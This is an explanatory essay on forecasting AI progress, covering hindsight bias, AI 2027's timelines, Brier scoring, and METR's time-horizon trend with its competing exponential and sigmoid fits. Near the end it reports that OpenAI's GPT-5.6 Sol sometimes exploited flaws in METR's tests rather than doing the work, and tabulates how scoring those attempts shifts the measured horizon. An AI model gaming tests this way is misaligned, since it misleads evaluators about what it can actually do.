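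The scenario was also not quite its authors' forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they accepted less plausibility in return for detail. As with the IEA's solar scenarios, it may therefore be wrong to call it a failed prediction if 2027 passes uneventfully. But at least one author had considered the timeline a central estimate, so it's fair to judge the scenario's pace against what happens.

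The AI 2027 authors moved their dates later during 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them slightly earlier, and another update followed in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but thought that many such changes looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously". At about the same time, Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cited OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real work tasks that AI could reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 implied.

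### Why the tally can mislead

Questions that are still open distort a count of these results, which would suggest that forecasters of AI are usually too cautious. A 2022 prediction that AI would not reach some goal before 2030 can be proved wrong at any time, while a prediction that it would cannot be proved wrong until 2030. The failures of cautious forecasters therefore accumulate faster in the meantime.

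Suppose forecasters give each of 100 achievements a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and exactly 50 happen, 20 of them by 2025. The forecasters are perfectly calibrated. But a person who looks in 2025 only at the settled questions finds 20 achievements and no failures, and may conclude that the forecasters should have been far more confident.

The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it would still be open if AI had not succeeded. The probability of 2.3% was still a serious mistake, but a fair record needs to include the goals that AI has not reached. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled by mid-2025, and many of the rest are due to be settled in 2030.

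Selective quotation causes a similar problem. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. He had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. The forecast was impressive, but quoting only "He got it all right" makes it seem perfect.

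A writer can also truthfully report that forecasts are getting earlier or later, depending on the starting date they choose. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus community gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, two years later than its median at the end of 2024. By July 2026 the median had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032. Over six years, however, the same scorecard reports that expert medians in general had fallen from roughly 2060 to 2033.

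### What reduces hindsight bias

Warning people about hindsight bias hardly helps, as the drawbridge experiment showed. Asking them to think about a different outcome works better. In one of their 1977 experiments, Slovic and Fischhoff told people the result of a scientific study and asked how they would have explained the opposite result. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

In 1988 Arkes and colleagues tried a similar method with neuropsychologists judging a medical case. Asking them for one reason in favour of each possible diagnosis reduced the share who showed the bias. In 2002, however, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that asking people for as many as ten ways an event could have turned out differently made the bias worse. Thinking of ten was hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been likely.

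Someone who thinks that scaling was bound to succeed could try explaining why it might have failed. One explanation is Kaplan and colleagues' conjecture that models would stop improving at about a trillion parameters. Another is that the loss might have kept falling while the models remained poor at reasoning. Neither would have seemed strange in 2020.

A written forecast protects against misremembering, and adding a probability lets readers measure how wrong it was. One common measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95, one of 8.6% scores 0.84, and one of 50% scores 0.25.

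The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance, then saying 20% gives an expected score of

0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16.

A forecast of 0% would give 0.20, and a forecast of 50% would give 0.25, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating to look bold or by moving toward 50% to look careful.

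Formal forecasts may also be more accurate than casual ones. In 2022, Steinhardt thought AI researchers had underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters. A year later he found that experts who had entered the tournament did better than the generalists. He partly attributed the difference to effort, since his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, but also suspected that experts who choose to register forecasts are more likely to be right.

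Forecasters benefit from recording their reasoning as well as the number. Steinhardt had listed the ways he expected MATH scores to improve, so he could check his reasons as well as his forecast. Most of these improvements happened, but he found that he had forgotten an important one, that newer models would be trained on more text as well as being larger. Without the list, he might easily have falsely remembered thinking of it.

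Long-range forecasts need earlier checkpoints. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but wished the company had also predicted what would happen before then. Forecasts also need exact terms. After the 2023 deadline, a system that could run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH, and readers of Steinhardt's article argued over whether that should count, because human contestants had not been allowed calculators.

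Even a careful forecaster can misjudge her own record. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a series of new AI proofs, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed. When she graded it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the outcome more ambiguous than she had assumed.

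## METR's time horizon and the choice of curve

One trend that AI 2027 tracked was the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures this length and plots it against time, and journalists have compared the chart to Moore's Law. By early 2026, people had drawn at least three curves through its points. One doubled every seven months, another doubled every three months, and a third levelled off at a few hours.

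### From timed tasks to a trend line

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes a person about three seconds. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast.

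METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them to find out how long the tasks take. It set each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

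Systems succeed less often on longer tasks. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the system should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

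The last step is to plot each leading system's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date and fit a straight line. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. According to the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI systems usually finish much faster. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) put those for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The human times are for people new to the work, who can be much slower than those who know it well. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

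Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any single point, because a suite of unusually easy tasks would raise every system's horizon together. The slope also matters more to a forecast than the level, as with Moravec's estimates for the brain. If all the measured horizons were ten times too high, any future milestone would arrive only about 23 months later than forecast.

### Three starting years

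In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend from three starting years. The first three columns of the table below come from that update. The last two extrapolate at the new rates from the update's 320-minute time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. A working month is 167 hours.

| Systems released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 | Horizon reaches one working month |
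|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

For the first row, the calculation is

320 × 2^(365/196.5) = 1,160 minutes, or 19 hours.

The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest after one year and 23 times the lowest after two. All three forecasts use the same measurements and the same kind of curve.

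The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At the middle doubling time, those endpoints grow to 20 and 84 hours a year later, a range almost as wide as the one the three starting years produce.

Two later readings were closest to the steepest line. By early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the three lines had reached 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours, and METR's reading, as later corrected, was about 12 hours. By the end of March, the lines had reached 8.3, 10.5 and 14.4 hours, and METR's reading for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated that month, was at least 16 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, 2026). This is only weak evidence for the faster pace, because METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, that would be a range of 6 to 24 hours, which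 includes all three forecasts.

### When a later start is justified

If an analyst chooses a starting year because the points after it are high, the slope is steep partly because the analyst selected on the outcome. A later start is more convincing if somebody proposed it before the latest data arrived, or if there is a reason for it apart from the chart.

The 2024 start at least partly passes the first of these tests. Kwa and colleagues had already written in March 2025 that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the possible new doubling time as four months. A hindcast can check that rate against later systems, using the 222 days between o3 and Opus 4.5.

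| Task suite | o3 | Opus 4.5 if doubling every 207 days | Opus 4.5 if doubling every four months | Opus 4.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 94 minutes | 198 minutes | 332 minutes | 289 minutes |
| New | 121 minutes | 254 minutes | 427 minutes | 320 minutes |

The result was closer to the faster pace on the old suite and about halfway between the two paces on the new one. The hindcast is slightly biased against the faster pace because it starts from o3, which was well above the long-run line. Even so, it does not support a doubling time as short as 89 days.

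Faster growth from 2024 would also have a plausible cause. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for successful attempts). The online post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth did speed up, from about threefold per year before 2024 to about tenfold. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. However, this explanation supports starting the faster trend in late 2024 rather than in January, and the later start would leave very few systems from which to estimate a slope.

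Part of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's change of task suite, which by itself shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. That raises the implied growth from 10-fold to 17-fold a year. METR's new time-horizon estimates were 35% and 57% lower than before for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and regards the new suite as better overall.

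The long tasks matter most for measuring recent systems, but METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rates at eight hours or more. If its researchers overestimated how long the others take, they also overestimated the acceleration. Such errors would affect the long-run line less, because it covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000.

### How the fitted curve moves the readings

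In March 2026 METR (2026) reported a mistake in its method. The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every system's curve a little too shallow. For the strongest systems this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks, and removing the penalty lowered their horizons by up to 20%. The January doubling times predate the correction, but it hardly changes them. Over a trend of six doublings, lowering the final horizon by 20% lengthens the doubling time by about 6%.

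Other choices matter more for a single system. METR artificially changed the data for Opus 4.6 by counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. A logistic curve implies that a strong system almost never fails an easy task. Because Opus 4.6 occasionally did, the procedure had to fit a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve and so gave a shorter horizon.

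METR also recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 using only its private tasks, and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from excluding a few public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well, so a handful of tasks can change the result considerably. The scores on those tasks seem to be genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers.

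Errors in the human times push the longest horizons upwards. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many that are shorter than they appear. A rough correction lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes on all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private ones. METR warns against relying on these figures, because the method extrapolates from data with added noise to data with none. Most of the alternatives it tried gave lower horizons for recent systems, though they stayed within the published intervals.

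### A sigmoid through the same points

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued doubling. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Its inflection, the point where the horizon grows fastest in minutes per day, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had fitted a sigmoid to their earlier data and reported an inflection far in the future.

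The sigmoid missed the horizons by about 5 minutes on average, and METR's exponential missed them by about 18 (the square roots of the mean squared errors that Ge and colleagues give). The comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the early systems very little weight. Predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes, adds about as much error as being 3% off on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

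They do not print the sigmoid's ceiling, but readers can estimate it, because a sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, which here falls on 6 June. The systems released on either side of that date were o3, with a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, with 109. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes for 6 June, so the ceiling was a little over 200 minutes, or roughly three and a half hours.

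Later measurements used the new task suite, which raised some horizons. The largest increase METR reported was 55%, for GPT-5, so the last column of the next table raises the ceiling by the same percentage, from 200 minutes to 310.

| Reading | Minutes | Multiple of a 200-minute ceiling | Multiple of a 310-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 289 | 1.4 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new suite | 320 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
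| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 431 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | 719 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 960 | At least 4.8 | At least 3.1 |

The fitted sigmoid was too low, and the changed suite cannot account for the difference. Opus 4.6's time horizon falls to the raised ceiling only if one also drops the public tasks and corrects for noisy timings, and even then Mythos Preview's exceeds it.

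METR's long-run exponential was also too low. In METR's January note, it reaches 167 hours in 2030. Even if it reached that level on the first day of the year, its 207-day doubling time would put it at only 1.4 hours in early February 2026, about an eighth of the time horizon measured for Opus 4.6. The systems of early 2026 are therefore evidence against the sigmoid, but they don't confirm the original exponential.

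### What the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a plateau. They treat a system's ability as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and its training in reasoning, each of which follows a sigmoid. Their theorem concerns a simplified version with k technologies whose inflections are evenly spaced, a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

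Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard sigmoid. Before the first inflection, f grows roughly as e^(kx). Between the first and last inflections, it still grows, but at a falling percentage rate. After the last, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

This is because growth rates add when quantities multiply. Suppose each of three technologies would double the total every year by itself. Together they raise it eightfold a year. Growth falls to fourfold a year when the first levels off, to twofold when the second does, and stops when the third does.

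The proof is sound, but the plateau follows from fixing the number of technologies in advance. In the stacked S-curves that people use to explain progress in chips, new technologies keep arriving and the trend continues. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model's forecast depends on whether one expects another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

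When they fitted the two-technology version to METR's data, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for language models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. That curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. It fitted less well than the plain sigmoid, with a typical error of 14 minutes, and its plateau comes a year later. Two reasonable S-curves fitted to the same 15 points thus led to different conclusions about whether the fastest growth was already over.

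### Whether the sigmoid was obviously wrong

To judge the paper's ceiling of three and a half hours fairly, one has to consider what was known on 9 February 2026, the date on the preprint. METR published a reading for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, lowered it to 12 hours in a March correction, and added Mythos Preview in May. These later results make it easy to call the ceiling absurd in October 2026.

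At least one contrary measurement was already public. METR had added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December at 289 minutes on the old suite, well above the ceiling, but Ge and colleagues left it out of their fit. METR's interval for it ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so a true horizon below 200 minutes was still possible. A careful reader in February could have said that the ceiling was probably too low and that the fit should have included Opus 4.5, but could not have known that a measurement of at least 12 hours would follow in less than two weeks.

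METR objects to logistic curves more generally in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new readings. It calls them a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and adds that when the data cover only the left side of such a curve, tiny differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. The second point is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, and METR had that reason before the outcome was known. The first is weaker, since growth towards a distant ceiling shows no sign of slowing either.

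Ge and colleagues also claimed less than their critics may remember. They said their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Two later measurements can refute a ceiling of 200 minutes, but they cannot show that a plateau was implausible in February. Anyone who now thinks it was implausible should be able to say what probability they gave it at the time.

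### Minutes and difficulty

A straight line on METR's chart suggests that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, using which systems had solved each task to estimate its difficulty.

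The difficulty of tasks for AIs rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks held out of the fitting. The new curves predicted success better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems of GPT-4's era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons for these systems lie outside METR's 95% intervals, but the results for the strongest systems barely changed.

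This could undermine the steep trend since 2024, because the earliest systems in that trend were in the flat region. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite. Perhaps the horizon then grew quickly only because small improvements were enough to move systems across the flat region.

Two pieces of evidence count against that. First, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Second, growth was also fast above the flat region. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months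 later, doubling about every 113 days.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they fitted their curves without using release dates. Their result matters more for extrapolation. Nobody knows whether the relationship will stay steady for tasks that take people weeks, flatten again, or become much steeper.

### If computing grows more slowly

None of these curves includes a cause. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tied the time horizon to the amount of computation that developers use. In their model, the horizon depends on the computation used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms in turn improve as developers run more experiments, which also need computation. Since both the horizon and computation grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that

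future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past computing growth) × future computing growth.

If the growth rate of computing halves, a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

They then used OpenAI's own projections, in which its computing grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On those projections, systems reach a horizon of one working month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for higher thresholds because systems reach them later, after more of the slowdown.

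This is a better way to argue for a slowdown than fitting a sigmoid, because the bend comes from budgets that people can check. But the evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with computation at similar rates in both, but levelled off a little for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

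The model also assumes that the horizon had grown at a constant rate. If its growth sped up in 2024 while growth in computing did not, something other than computing contributed, and a slowdown in computing might not delay the horizon's growth by as much as the model predicts.

The most important assumption is that more researchers, human or artificial, could not improve algorithms faster without more computation. This rules out the possibility that AI systems accelerate AI research by themselves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allowed for that possibility and held computation fixed. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations. METR's trend was one of his inputs, so the same trend can support a forecast of either delay or acceleration.

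Small assumptions about acceleration have large effects on forecasts. In a January note, METR considers the argument that a system as capable as people would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. In the AI 2027 group's forecasting model, one parameter controls how quickly that happens, and changing it moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

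### Above 16 hours

METR's chart has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours and few that come close. Once a system completes most of the long tasks, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time lies beyond the data, and the analyst has to extrapolate the logistic curve to estimate it.

By the formula, the data can then do little to distinguish systems with different horizons. With β equal to 1, a system with a 100-hour horizon should complete 77% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon should complete 90%. If the suite contained ten such tasks, the two systems would differ by about one success. A single faulty task or wrong length estimate could hide that difference or create a false one. In a progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated".

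Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the work.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

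METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, but a writer could still use them to support almost any of the trend lines. On 26 June 2026, the date of METR's report, the seven-month line from Opus 4.5 reaches 11.3 hours, exactly the value in the first row. The line since 2024 reaches 28 hours on that date, between the first row and the second. The match with the first row is a coincidence, and the trend is meant to follow the leading system at each date, which by METR's readings was still Mythos Preview.

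METR's chart has had no new point since then. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described it as ending with Mythos in May, and METR lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the systems without a reading. Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October, still gives the doubling time as four to seven months, which implies 3.3-fold to 8-fold growth over a year.
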